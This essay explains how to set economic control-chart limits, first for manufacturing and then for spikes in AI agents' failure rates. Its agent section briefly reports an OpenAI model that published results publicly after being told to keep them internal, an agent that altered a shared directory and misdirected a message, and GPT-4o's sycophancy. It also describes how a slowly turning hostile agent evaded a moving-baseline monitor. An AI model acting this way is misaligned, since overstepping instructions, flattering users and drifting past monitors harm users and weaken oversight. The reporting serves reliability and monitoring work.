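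Few companies seem to have used these models. Simpson and Keats attribute this to complex mathematics and numerous inputs that are hard to estimate, citing a 1977 survey by Saniga and Shirland and a 1974 paper by Chiu and Wetherill. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) reported that no analytical method had yet found wide use. This shows that the models were inconvenient, but not that they save no money. Software has since removed most of the mathematical difficulty, but it can't supply the missing cost records.

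Flaig wrote his 2011 article in reply to Davis Balestracci, who had defended three sigma as a balance that Shewhart found in practice and said his own experience confirmed it. In the comments, Steven Ouellette, an engineer who trains people in statistics, sided with Flaig and criticised methods that are "approximately right except when it is drastically wrong". Balestracci replied that both sides were right in different settings. He thought some manufacturing problems need an expert's calculation, but most people in offices and services need to understand variation first.

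The figures above suggest that both are partly right. Three sigma is close to the cheapest limit over a wide range and very far from it outside that range, and a user can't tell which applies without some idea of the costs. A user who keeps the default is still making a judgement about costs without stating it.

### Adding limits on the error rates

Erwin Saniga proposed a compromise in 1989. His economic-statistical design is the cheapest plan that keeps false alarms below a stated rate and detects a given shift with at least a stated probability. *Statistically constrained economic design of the EWMA control chart*, by Montgomery, Torng and colleagues, extends the method to a chart that plots a weighted average of past results, with the most weight on the latest.

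The constraints directly address Woodall's complaints about false alarms and small shifts, but they can be expensive. On a two-sided chart, allowing at most one false alarm in 370 looks means t must be at least three. If the company also wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a shift at the first look, the shift must be at least 4.3 sigmas. Detecting a shift as large as the standard deviation of single items then requires samples of 19.

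Simpson and Keats object that people often choose such constraints arbitrarily, before they know what the constraints will cost. In a foundry example with shifts of three quarters of a standard deviation, requiring detection within eight samples on average added very little to the cost, while requiring it within four raised the cost to about 30 per cent above the optimum. They prefer to find the cheapest plan first and then examine the plans near it. In a version with larger shifts, a plan costing 1.3 per cent more than the cheapest raised the average number of samples between false alarms from 394 to 736 and cut the average number needed to detect a shift from 7.0 to 4.7. The second plan takes samples of two instead of one and spaces them further apart, so detection still takes about as many hours.

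The procedure makes good use of a flat cost curve. When several plans cost nearly the same, a company can choose the one its staff will trust and know how much more that choice costs.

### Run rules

A company that misses too many small shifts doesn't have to narrow its limits. It can keep three sigma and add rules about patterns of points. Western Electric's handbook gives four rules, and a chart that uses all of them signals when any of these happens on one side of the centre line:

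- One point falls beyond three sigmas.
- Two out of three successive points fall beyond two sigmas.
- Four out of five successive points fall beyond one sigma.
- Eight successive points fall on the same side.

In *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987), Champ and Woodall showed how to calculate the exact effect of adding runs rules to the chart. With all four rules, the average number of samples between false alarms falls from about 370 to about 92. In return, the chart detects a one-sigma shift after an average of about 9 samples instead of 44.

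Whether this is a good trade depends on the size of the shifts. The table assumes two-sided limits, one shift per 1,000 looks, F = $500 and M = $1,000.

| Chart | Cost per look, one-sigma shifts | Cost per look, three-sigma shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits alone | $45 | $3.35 |
| Cheapest single multiple | $21 (t = 2.4) | $3.06 (t = 3.2) |
| Three-sigma limits with all four rules | $15 | $7.12 |

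The rules save more than any change of limit could when shifts are one sigma, but they more than double the cost when shifts are three sigma, because the plain chart already detects those in two samples and the rules mostly add false alarms. Turning on all four rules in the software therefore has a much larger economic effect than moving the limit from 3 to 3.2.

Ho's results are less favourable to the rules. When he let the sample size vary, adding rules lowered the cost in only 3 of the 22 examples, by at most about 2 per cent. In all three, the best choice added only the rule about two points out of three. The rules are worth more where the company can't enlarge its samples, for example because it can inspect only the items that arrive in a month.

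### Cumulative sums and scheduled searches

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart gathers evidence more systematically. To detect increases, it keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes at each look:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + y − k)

Here y is how many sigmas the latest point lies above the centre line, and k is an allowance, often half the shift that the company wants to detect. The chart signals when the total S exceeds a chosen value H, and a second total does the same for decreases.

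One of Simpson and Keats's designs has k = 0.625 and H = 4. It gives a false alarm about once in 394 looks, slightly less often than three-sigma limits, and finds a 1.25-sigma shift in 7 looks on average instead of 25. Using the figures in the last table, it costs about $8 per look instead of $26. However, it is less likely to catch a large shift at the first look. If the total starts at zero, a point has to be more than 4.6 sigmas above the centre line to signal immediately. After a three-sigma shift, the chance of that is about 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a three-sigma limit.

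Companies can manage the extra arithmetic. Simpson and Keats report that DuPont alone monitored 60,000 CUSUM charts a day. *Economic control chart policies for monitoring variables* (Saniga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2006) compares the costs of economically designed CUSUM charts and ordinary charts of averages for many combinations of inputs. The CUSUM chart cost far less in some regions, while the ordinary chart did practically as well in others.

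They also found regions where searching at regular intervals was cheaper than either chart. Half-sigma shifts can produce this result even in the simple model. Suppose F is $500, M is $5,000, and one half-sigma shift, up or down, begins per 1,000 looks. The best single multiple for the limits is about 1.8 sigma, and a chart using it costs $82 per look. Searching every 14 looks without plotting anything costs $73 per look. Three-sigma limits would let a shift run for about 155 looks and cost well over $600 per look. The $73 figure assumes that a scheduled search always finds a half-sigma shift if one is present, which may be optimistic for such a small shift.

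At the other extreme, a shift may do no harm. Baudin describes a Honda engine plant with no control charts in its machine shop. Its engineers said that their machine tools could hold tolerances ten times tighter than necessary, and that their few quality problems came from operators picking the wrong parts in assembly. Baudin thinks charts in the machine shop would produce only false alarms. In the cost model, M is close to zero there, so a search prompted by a chart would not pay for itself, whatever multiple of sigma set the limits.

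## What false investigations and missed shifts cost with AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, reading the result and choosing again. A company can plot the share of its agent's runs, or attempts at a task, that fail each hour, much as Shewhart plotted the share of telephone apparatus that failed inspection each month. An error spike is an hour in which a much larger share of runs fails than usual, either by chance or because something has changed.

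Suppose an agent handles 400 runs an hour and usually fails 5 per cent of them. An average hour has 20 failures, and the hourly failure rate has a sigma of 1.1 percentage points. A fault that doubles the failure rate shifts it by 4.6 sigmas and adds 20 failures an hour. Whether a spike is worth investigating depends on F, M and s. Since the start of 2025, companies and researchers have published useful evidence on s and some on M, but most of F is still guesswork.

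Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder with agents. An agent can respond promptly and still do the wrong thing, so *The CASE Framework* (2026) includes decision quality, task completion and cost per operation in an agent's reliability, along with availability.

### The cost of a needless investigation

Most of F is engineers' time, and Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes engineers as scarce even at the largest organisations. An investigation that takes one engineer three hours at $100 an hour costs $300. The hours and the hourly rate are assumptions, and a company should replace them with figures from its own records.

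Three hours may be too low an estimate, because it is hard to know when to stop looking. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that came and went depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. When an engineer can't reproduce a failure, the cause may be a bug like this one, or there may be no bug to find.

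Software can do some of the sorting. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that reads the records an agent already produces and stops runs that look wrong. It took a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model. One rule stopped a run at the second tool or formatting error. Of the runs it stopped, 85 per cent were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of all runs. Another rule looked for numbers in the answer that no tool had returned. Only 24 per cent of the runs it flagged were wrong, which is worse than stopping runs at random, partly because it mistook list numbering and pieces of dates for invented figures.

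Machine time costs almost nothing, but the savings depend on how well the triage rules separate true alarms from false ones. If automated triage dismisses half of the false alarms and keeps every true one, it halves the average F. If it also dismisses a fifth of the true alarms, each shift lasts 25 per cent longer.

Some alerts require much less work than an engineer's search. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running session and prompt the user to look. If the monitor was wrong, the user lets the session continue, so F is a few minutes of attention and some delay. OpenAI made the first version "deliberately conservative" and then tuned it to interrupt people less. Shewhart made a similar choice for short records.

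An engineer who has found nothing may still change the agent's instructions, or prompt, as a precaution. This is the Western Electric mistake of adjusting a steady machine. It is hard to notice because, if the spike was chance, the next hour will probably be close to average whatever anyone does, and the new prompt will seem to have worked.

Even well-founded changes can do harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. Together they probably helped make the model sycophantic (too eager to please its users). At Anthropic, engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but removing it exposed a deeper bug. Neither company was reacting to noise, and a change made in response to noise carries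 the same kind of risk without the expected benefit.

Suppose also that one needless search in five leads to a change, that one in ten of those changes does harm, and that the harm costs M an hour for ten hours. The cost of a false alarm, F, is then $300 + 0.2M, so false alarms cost more at a company whose faults are expensive. Testing every change on stored runs before release would reduce the 0.2M.

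### The cost of an undetected shift

With hourly checks, M is the number of runs per hour times the rise in the failure rate times the average cost of a failure. The first two are fairly easy to measure.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. The estimated rate of critical failures, mostly audio and video falling out of sync, rose from 2.8 per cent to a peak of 6.3 per cent in May and then fell to 2.5 per cent. The agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, so the rise meant about 7 to 19 more critical failures an hour. Part of the rise may reflect a change in the jobs people were applying for. Each failure affected someone's job application, a harm that might not appear in the company's accounts.

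The number of affected requests can be a poor guide to the number of failed runs. The first of Anthropic's three bugs initially sent 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. If an agent made 50 requests in a run, and each had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, about a third of runs would include at least one misrouted request. But the routing was "sticky", so later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, which concentrated the damage on fewer users. The model also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a misrouted request did not always make a run fail. Around 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the period.

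The loss from each failure varies far more. It is smallest when the agent tries again and succeeds, which uses only a little extra computing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a worse failure from a benchmark that simulates a company. The agent altered a shared directory of users instead of searching it, a message went to the wrong person, and the agent then spent 81 turns waiting. The waiting wasted only computing time, but outside a simulation nobody could unsend the message.

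A long-running OpenAI model published results on a public site after someone had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already used the results in their own work.

Rare failures like these can account for most of the average cost. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost ten cents and the other one costs $1,000. The average failure costs $10.10, and 20 extra failures an hour cost $202. If only one failure in 1,000 is expensive, the same 20 failures cost about $22. In either case, an hour with 40 failures will usually contain no expensive one, so a company can't learn its M from a few bad hours.

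A single failure that costs more than an investigation is worth investigating even when the hourly failure rate hasn't spiked, so the worst failures don't belong on a chart of hourly rates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends counting unauthorised changes to outside systems separately from task completion.

### How often agents change

An agent can change when its owner edits the prompt or code, when a supplier changes the model, or when a tool or the workload changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists timeouts and changes to a tool's interface or data format among the causes of failure. It lists weak control over changes among the conditions that let failures go unnoticed.

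The best measurement of changes made by suppliers comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints, each of which is one supplier's copy of one model, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words, or parts of words, of its reply. Over 42.8 endpoint-years they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Almost all affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be the most stable.

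These are suspected changes because nobody confirmed them. Two suppliers declined to give details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. To avoid false positives, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum. A threshold of three standard deviations would have produced about 500 false alarms in some 375,000 hourly checks, even if the statistic had been normally distributed. The high threshold made sense for counting changes reliably, but it is weak evidence of which limit would cost least for a company that wants to catch them.

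The next table sets this rate beside two records of announced or deliberate changes.

| Kind of change | Record | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected silent change to a model, all suppliers | 37 in 42.8 endpoint-years | 10,100 hours |
| The same, supplier with the highest rate | 9 in 4.1 endpoint-years | 4,000 hours |
| Major update to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness | 5 in about a year | 1,750 hours |
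| Release of new code or prompts for the interviewing agent | 3 in 158 days | 1,260 hours |

Most of these changes probably did no harm, so the rates overstate s for each source. The rates also leave out changes in tools and workload. Between March and May 2026, the share of software jobs among the interviews Zhang and Esposito studied rose from 17 to 27 per cent. A harder mix of work can raise an agent's failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed. The company may still want to know about the rise, but it wouldn't find the cause by searching the code.

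Small tests give weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written with Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and takes this as a sign of a silent change in the supplier's systems. Either such a change or chance could explain the result, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and would sometimes produce a single pass followed by a single failure. The paper's comparisons between model versions are more convincing. Some versions returned an empty result or the wrong programming language where others did what the prompt asked.

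A constant s is a poor fit here because many shifts begin with a release. A spike an hour after a release is more likely to reflect a real shift than the same spike after a quiet month. On 29 August 2025, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the routing bug much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change.

### Combining the costs

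We can calculate the cost ratio K = sM / F for three versions of the 400-run agent that differ only in what a failure costs. We assume one harmful shift per 1,000 hours, a round figure in line with the table.

| | Failure leads to a retry | Failure needs a person to fix it | Failure destroys a record | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra failures an hour | 20 | 20 | 20 | Assumed |
| Cost of each | $0.50 | $25 | $500 | Assumed |
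| M | $10 | $500 | $10,000 | Calculated |
| F | $302 | $400 | $2,300 | Assumed time and risk of a harmful change |
| s | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Measured rates of change, assumed share harmful |
| K | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 0.0043 | Calculated |

M differs by a factor of 1,000 between the first agent and the last. K also differs, by a factor of about 130, because a needless change does more damage where faults are expensive. On these assumptions, K can't rise above 0.005 however large M becomes. If a company stopped its engineers from making untested changes, that ceiling would no longer apply, and its cheapest control limit would be narrower.

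### Shifts that evaluations missed

The detection probability w must also be estimated, and two well-documented incidents show how low it can be. Anthropic's first bug began on 5 August 2025. Users complained early in the month, but the company could not easily distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after two more bugs had appeared. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, reports fixes for all the known causes on 12 September and marks the incident closed on 17 September.

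Some of this delay would be understandable on a small chart. The table assumes that 5 per cent of runs usually fail and that a fault affects 0.8 per cent of runs, all of which fail. The waits come from the binomial distribution with a three-sigma upper limit.

| Runs graded each hour | Size of shift, sigmas | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 81 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 23 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 1.5 hours |

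A fault striking 16 per cent of runs would almost certainly cross the limit in the first hour, even with 100 graded runs.

Anthropic serves millions of users, so it had plenty of runs. But its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because the model recovered so well from single mistakes. The plotted numbers barely moved, so no choice of t would have helped. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive ones and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

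With the sycophantic update, some of the numbers may have moved the wrong way. OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, but later called this the wrong decision.

If a good test result is equally likely with or without a fault, it has a likelihood ratio of one and shouldn't change the odds that the fault is present. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and people may rate a flattering model more highly, so the good results were little or no evidence against the testers' impression. That impression was also weak evidence, but it concerned the fault in question.

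OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw the update on Monday. That was fast compared with Anthropic's month. But ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and no one has estimated the cost of giving some of them bad advice for three days.

The long-running model of 2026 also failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured. Each action could look acceptable even when the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved, so counting bad actions missed the problem. OpenAI had limited the model to monitored internal use, which kept M down while the company learned what to look for. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, added the session monitor and replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably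 more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

### Errors in grading

Inspectors could measure a telephone part, but for many agent tasks another language model, called a judge, decides whether a run succeeded. The judge's mistakes affect the costs of both false investigations and missed shifts.

Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of the failures in the 400-run agent and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the successes. When the true failure rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, the rate on the chart rises only from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent. The judge's errors shrink the shift from 4.6 sigmas to 2.7 and raise the average wait for a point beyond the three-sigma limit from about 1.2 checks to 2.5.

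Steady errors like these only make the chart slower to detect a real change, since the centre line already includes them. A change in the judge is worse. If a new version wrongly fails 8 per cent of successes instead of 5, the charted rate rises by two sigmas while the agent stays the same. About one hour in five would then cross the limit, and people would keep investigating the agent and finding nothing until someone checked the judge.

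*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a company can't generally measure them on one agent and apply them to another. The same should hold for one agent before and after a shift, which is when the chart depends on a reliable judge. The paper recommends checking a random sample of runs. Its argument is mathematical, and it leaves testing on real agents with working judges to future work.

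Human graders have the same problem, and there are measurements of it. Two reviewers of the interviewing agent scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations apart on an overall index. When the stricter one joined in May, the raw average stopped improving, and its trend over the whole period was close to zero. After Zhang and Esposito corrected for which reviewer gave each score, the index rose by about 0.1 standard deviations a month, an improvement that a company looking at the raw chart would have missed.

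The reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, and hardly at all about events, such as whether the video froze. This is a reason to plot events where possible when charting agent failures. The reviewer who was stricter on the index was more lenient on critical failures, so a single overall correction wouldn't work. Zhang and Esposito advise giving part of every batch to two reviewers and treating each new version of a judge model as a new reviewer.

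Grading also takes time. In one batch, reviewers signed off half of the scores about seven days or more after the interview. With a seven-day delay, a shift on an hourly chart would go on for about 168 checks before the first graded point could show it, while a narrower limit might save only one or two checks. A fast judge with mediocre accuracy can therefore be more economical than an accurate reviewer who takes a week, as long as someone audits the judge.

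### Alerting on an error budget

Companies that run large online services already have a method for deciding when to interrupt an engineer. They set a target, called a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding over 30 days. The 0.1 per cent that may fail is the error budget. The burn rate is how fast the service uses up that budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days.

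Google's *Alerting on SLOs* shows that an alert set to go off whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1 per cent could go off 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its target. Google instead suggests calling an engineer when the service uses 2 per cent of its 30-day error budget in an hour. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. Google also suggests calling an engineer when the service uses 5 per cent in six hours, and opening a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10 per cent in three days.

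This is much like Shewhart's economic argument. The budget represents the harm users will tolerate, and the ticket is a response to slower damage, with a smaller F than a call in the night. Like Shewhart, Google prefers a shared rule. It strongly advises against separate alert settings for each of 100 small services, because nobody could manage them, but it does sort requests into five classes by importance and give the classes different targets.

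The burn rate doesn't account for ordinary variation. Its threshold is set from the target, so it is the same whether a service handles ten requests an hour or ten million, although sigma differs by a factor of 1,000. At ten requests an hour and a 99.9 per cent target, one failed request uses 13.9 per cent of the month's error budget and triggers an immediate call to an engineer. Google recognises this problem and suggests combining small services or generating artificial requests, both of which increase the sample.

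Agents tend to have the opposite problem, because their usual failure rates are high. If the 400-run agent has a target of 94 per cent success, a burn rate of 14.4 means that 86 per cent of runs fail in an hour, which is about 75 sigmas above the centre line. With any target below about 93 per cent, the alert could never go off, because more than 100 per cent of runs would have to fail. Google makes the same point about a 90 per cent target.

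If this agent's failure rate doubles to 10 per cent, neither rule for calling an engineer is triggered. The three-day average passes the budgeted 6 per cent after about 14 hours and produces a ticket, whereas a three-sigma limit would usually signal in the first hour or two. In the roughly 13 hours between the two, the agent fails about 260 more times than usual. Waiting for the ticket is sensible if each failure costs 50 cents, because the delay then costs $130, but not if each costs $500, which brings the total to $130,000.

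If a company instead set its target at the agent's usual rate, the three-day average would be over budget about half the time even when nothing was wrong, so a ticket would be very weak evidence of a problem.

### Control charts applied to agents

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) applied Shewhart's limits to simulated groups of agents that question one another and remember the answers. They reduced the group's behaviour at each step to one number and set limits around its average. Most experiments had five agents and 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time.

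With a centre line fixed from an early stretch of the simulation, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps removed most of these alarms but left the chart weak at detecting gradual changes. When one agent turned hostile within ten steps, the chart signalled clearly. When it turned hostile over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the chart rarely signalled, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

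Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. A fixed baseline raises spending on false alarms, while a moving one lets slow shifts run longer. They tested limits at two, three and five standard deviations, without assigning costs to any of them, and slower attacks were harder to detect at all three. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple stand-in for the repeated trials, so it is less certain that the detection rates apply to real agents than that the general pattern does.

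A moving window also widens the limits, because any drift within the window inflates the estimate of sigma. The bad stretches in Shewhart's insulation data would have had the same effect.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to detect a change quickly while controlling false alarms. It notes that successive results from a language model may depend on earlier ones. Dependence matters for hourly failure rates because a slow tool or a difficult customer can make many runs fail in the same hour. The binomial sigma is then too small, and false alarms are more frequent than calculated.

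Zhang and Esposito come closest to an economic design for agents. They adapt Duncan's reasoning to an agent whose reliability drifts gradually instead of shifting suddenly. When sampling error is small, their cheapest interval between evaluations is √(2c / κq), where c is the cost of evaluating one batch, q measures how fast reliability drifts per week, and κ converts uncertainty about reliability into money. If drift is four times as fast, the cheapest interval is half as long.

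They estimate that an evaluation of the interviewing agent loses its value after about five weeks, by which point the agent could have drifted by as much as the biggest change they saw after any release. They call the estimate imprecise, and it rests on a few sudden steps, so Duncan's model of jumps may fit this agent better than their own model of drift. They also prove that an evaluation is worth nothing if the company can't change its repairs in response to the result. By that argument, a company with no engineer free to follow up an alarm would save money by not plotting the chart.

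## Limits for spikes in agent errors

In a hypothetical deployment, an agent finishes 500 graded tasks an hour and normally fails 4 per cent of them, or 20. About once every two weeks (336 hours), something changes and the failure rate rises to 7 per cent, or 35 tasks an hour, until someone finds the cause. An investigation that finds nothing costs $300. Only increases matter, so the chart has a single upper limit.

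### Setting the limit

Sigma is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 percentage points, so a rise of three points is a shift of 3.4 sigmas. The rise adds 15 failures an hour. If each failure costs $20, the running loss M is $300 an hour, the same as F, and the cost ratio K equals the shift rate, 1/336 or 0.003. The condition for the cheapest limit then gives t = 3.1.

If each failure costs $2,000, K rises to 0.3 and the cheapest t falls to 2.0. At 50 cents a failure, K is 0.00007 and the cheapest t is 3.8.

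These multiples come from the bell curve, but failure counts are whole numbers and follow the binomial distribution. Three sigmas above 20 failures is 33.1, so a three-sigma limit means investigating at 34 or more. The false-alarm probability is 0.135 per cent under the bell curve but 0.219 per cent under the binomial distribution, which has a longer upper tail.

The exact calculation applies the same cost formula to each whole-number threshold, using binomial probabilities. The false-alarm probability is the chance of reaching the threshold when 4 per cent of tasks fail, and the detection probability is the chance of reaching it when 7 per cent fail.

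| Investigate at | False-alarm probability | Detection probability | False alarms, per hour | Shifts, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 failures | 0.395% | 66% | $1.19 | $1.35 | $2.53 |
| 34 failures | 0.219% | 59% | $0.66 | $1.50 | $2.16 |
| 35 failures | 0.117% | 52% | $0.35 | $1.70 | $2.05 |
| 36 failures | 0.061% | 46% | $0.18 | $1.96 | $2.15 |
| 37 failures | 0.031% | 39% | $0.09 | $2.30 | $2.40 |

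The cheapest rule is to investigate at 35 failures, which corresponds to a limit anywhere from 3.2 to 3.4 sigma. A three-sigma limit costs ten cents an hour more, or about $35 between one shift and the next.

Every shift eventually produces one true alarm, so the chart gives one true alarm every 336 hours on average. With a threshold of 35, it also gives an average of 0.39 false alarms in that time, so 72 per cent of alarms are real. A threshold of 34 lowers this to 58 per cent.

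### A limit for each response

The $300 is the cost of sending an engineer. A company can also respond in cheaper or more drastic ways, and each has its own cost when nothing is wrong. Suppose automatic triage can compare the latest runs with earlier ones and restore the agent's previous version, and that doing this needlessly costs $3. Suppose also that halting the agent needlessly costs $5,000 in lost work.

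| Response | Cost of a failure | Cheapest t, bell curve | Cheapest exact threshold | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $0.50 | 3.8 | 39 failures | 0.002 | 98% |
| Engineer | $20 | 3.1 | 35 failures | 0.03 | 72% |
| Engineer | $2,000 | 2.0 | 29 failures | 0.75 | 9% |
| Automatic triage | $20 | 2.0 | 29 failures | 0.75 | 9% |
| Halting the agent | $20 | 3.7 | 38 failures | 0.004 | 95% |

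The normal curve and the exact calculation agree near two sigma but differ more further out. A halt at 38 failures corresponds to a multiple of sigma between 3.9 and 4.1, rather than the 3.7 given by the normal curve, because the curve underestimates how often chance alone produces very bad hours.

The third and fourth rows have the same limit because only the ratio of M to F matters. But a false alarm every 32 hours is a serious problem if people have to investigate it, though a minor one for software. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a monitoring system at Meta, treats developers as losing trust once more than 90 per cent of investigations are futile. An engineer at the $2,000 company would be just past that point. With three-sigma limits the engineer would see mostly real faults, but the total cost would rise from $112 to $151 an hour. Automating the first look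 is probably a better way to protect the engineer's trust.

The table treats each response as if it were the only one and always ended the fault. When one response leads to another, the calculation for the later one changes.

Suppose triage can't repair anything and only decides whether to call an engineer, passing on 10 per cent of false alarms and 95 per cent of true ones. A false alarm then costs $3 plus a 10 per cent chance of a $300 search, or $33 on average. The cheapest plan is to start triage at 32 failures and call an engineer whenever triage passes the alarm on. This costs $1.53 an hour, compared with $2.05 for an engineer alone, and leads to one needless search in 60 days.

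The engineer responds to lower readings than before because the triage result is also evidence. Triage is 9.5 times as likely to forward an alarm when there is a fault as when there isn't. Each extra failure on the chart multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.8, so a forwarded alarm adds about as much evidence of a fault as four more failures.

This assumes that triage errors are independent from hour to hour. If triage can't recognise a certain kind of fault, it will dismiss that fault every hour. Very high readings should therefore go straight to an engineer, whatever the triage result.

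Meta's system shows the benefit and the risk of such filters. It monitors about 800,000 series for performance regressions, which are changes that make software slower or more expensive to run. In one month, a first test flagged 3.96 million short-term changes on the company's PHP platform, and automatic filters reduced these to 217 reports for developers. Yoon and colleagues found one incident that the system had missed in the three years before the paper. A filter meant to remove harmless changes had removed a real regression, and a large service then ran with an error rate of 0.015 per cent.

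Developers confirmed 49 of the 217 reports as real and 21 as false. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying which they were, and took no action on the other 24. Although 70 per cent of the judged reports were real, the share among all 217 could be anywhere from 23 to 90 per cent. In two of the platform's four recorded performance incidents in 2023, the system had raised an alarm but developers didn't act on it in time.

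Most of the first 3.96 million changes disappeared by themselves, and the filter for such changes removed 99.7 per cent of the total. An agent's errors can spike in a similar way, for example when a supplier's server fails for half an hour. An investigation that starts after the server has recovered finds nothing to fix, even though the spike wasn't due to chance.

One way to avoid investigating brief spikes is to call an engineer only after two successive hours with at least 30 failures. In the invented deployment, this rule costs $2.47 an hour, 42 cents more than the best single threshold, because real shifts continue longer before the engineer is called. But it saves a $300 search each time a spike clears within the hour, so it is cheaper overall if such spikes happen more than about once a month.

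Meta waits longer before reporting smaller changes. On the same platform, one setting checks every half hour for increases of 3 per cent and reports them without waiting to see if they last. Another checks every two hours for increases as small as 0.005 per cent and uses six more hours of data to confirm that the change persists. The longer wait makes economic sense because a small regression wastes little in the meantime.

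Whether to halt the agent depends most on what has already been done about the alarm. The table covers only needless halts, but halting a faulty agent also costs money, because the agent would still have completed 93 per cent of its tasks. Suppose an engineer is already working on the alarm and will fix any fault within three hours. At $20 a failure, a halt then saves at most $900 and costs $5,000, so it isn't worthwhile whatever the reading. Halting would be worthwhile only if the fault were otherwise likely to run for more than about 17 hours, as it might over a weekend.

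If each failure costs $2,000, three more hours of a fault cost $90,000. Halting the agent is then cheaper than letting it run once the probability of a fault passes 5.6 per cent, which happens at 32 failures in an hour. This company should call an engineer at 29 failures and halt the agent at 32, even though there will usually be no fault.

### Many charts at once

A company with 200 agents might run 200 hourly charts. With three-sigma limits, it should expect about 6.5 false alarms a day if failure rates are normally distributed, or 10.5 using the exact binomial probabilities for 500 tasks.

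Whether the limits should be wider depends on how often each agent develops a fault. If each of the 200 agents develops one fault every two weeks, the cheapest threshold is still 35 failures on every chart. The company gets 5.6 false alarms a day, but it also gets 14 real ones, so the searches are worth their cost.

If the 200 agents together have only one shift in two weeks, K falls by a factor of 200 on each chart, and the bell-curve formula gives a cheapest t of 4.1. In the exact calculation, thresholds of 40 and 41 failures cost almost the same, about $6.30 an hour for all 200 charts. A three-sigma limit would cost $133 an hour, nearly all of it spent on false alarms, and only about one alarm in 150 would be real. With a threshold of 40 failures, 30 per cent of alarms are real, and a false alarm occurs about every six days. Detection is slower, however, so a shift lasts 4.7 hours on average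 instead of 1.7.

Shewhart's rule in *Economic Control of Quality* for several statistics that share a search doesn't apply here, because each alarm leads to a search of one agent. Statistical corrections for multiple tests often depend only on the number of charts. *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance*, a study of disease monitoring in Swiss animals, mentions the Bonferroni procedure, which divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of series. With 200 charts and an overall probability of 0.135 per cent an hour, each chart needs a limit at about 4.35 sigmas. This limit is close to the economic one when shifts are rare, but when every agent has a shift once in two weeks, it doubles the cost on each chart, adding about $430 an hour for all 200.

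Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) recommends this over a fixed threshold for monitoring many streams of data, using a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. The procedure ranks the charts by how improbable their latest readings would be if nothing were wrong, and lowers the threshold for an alarm when many are high at once. With 200 charts and a false discovery rate limit of 10 per cent, a single high chart must reach about 3.3 sigmas to raise an alarm, but if ten are high, about 2.6 sigmas each is enough.

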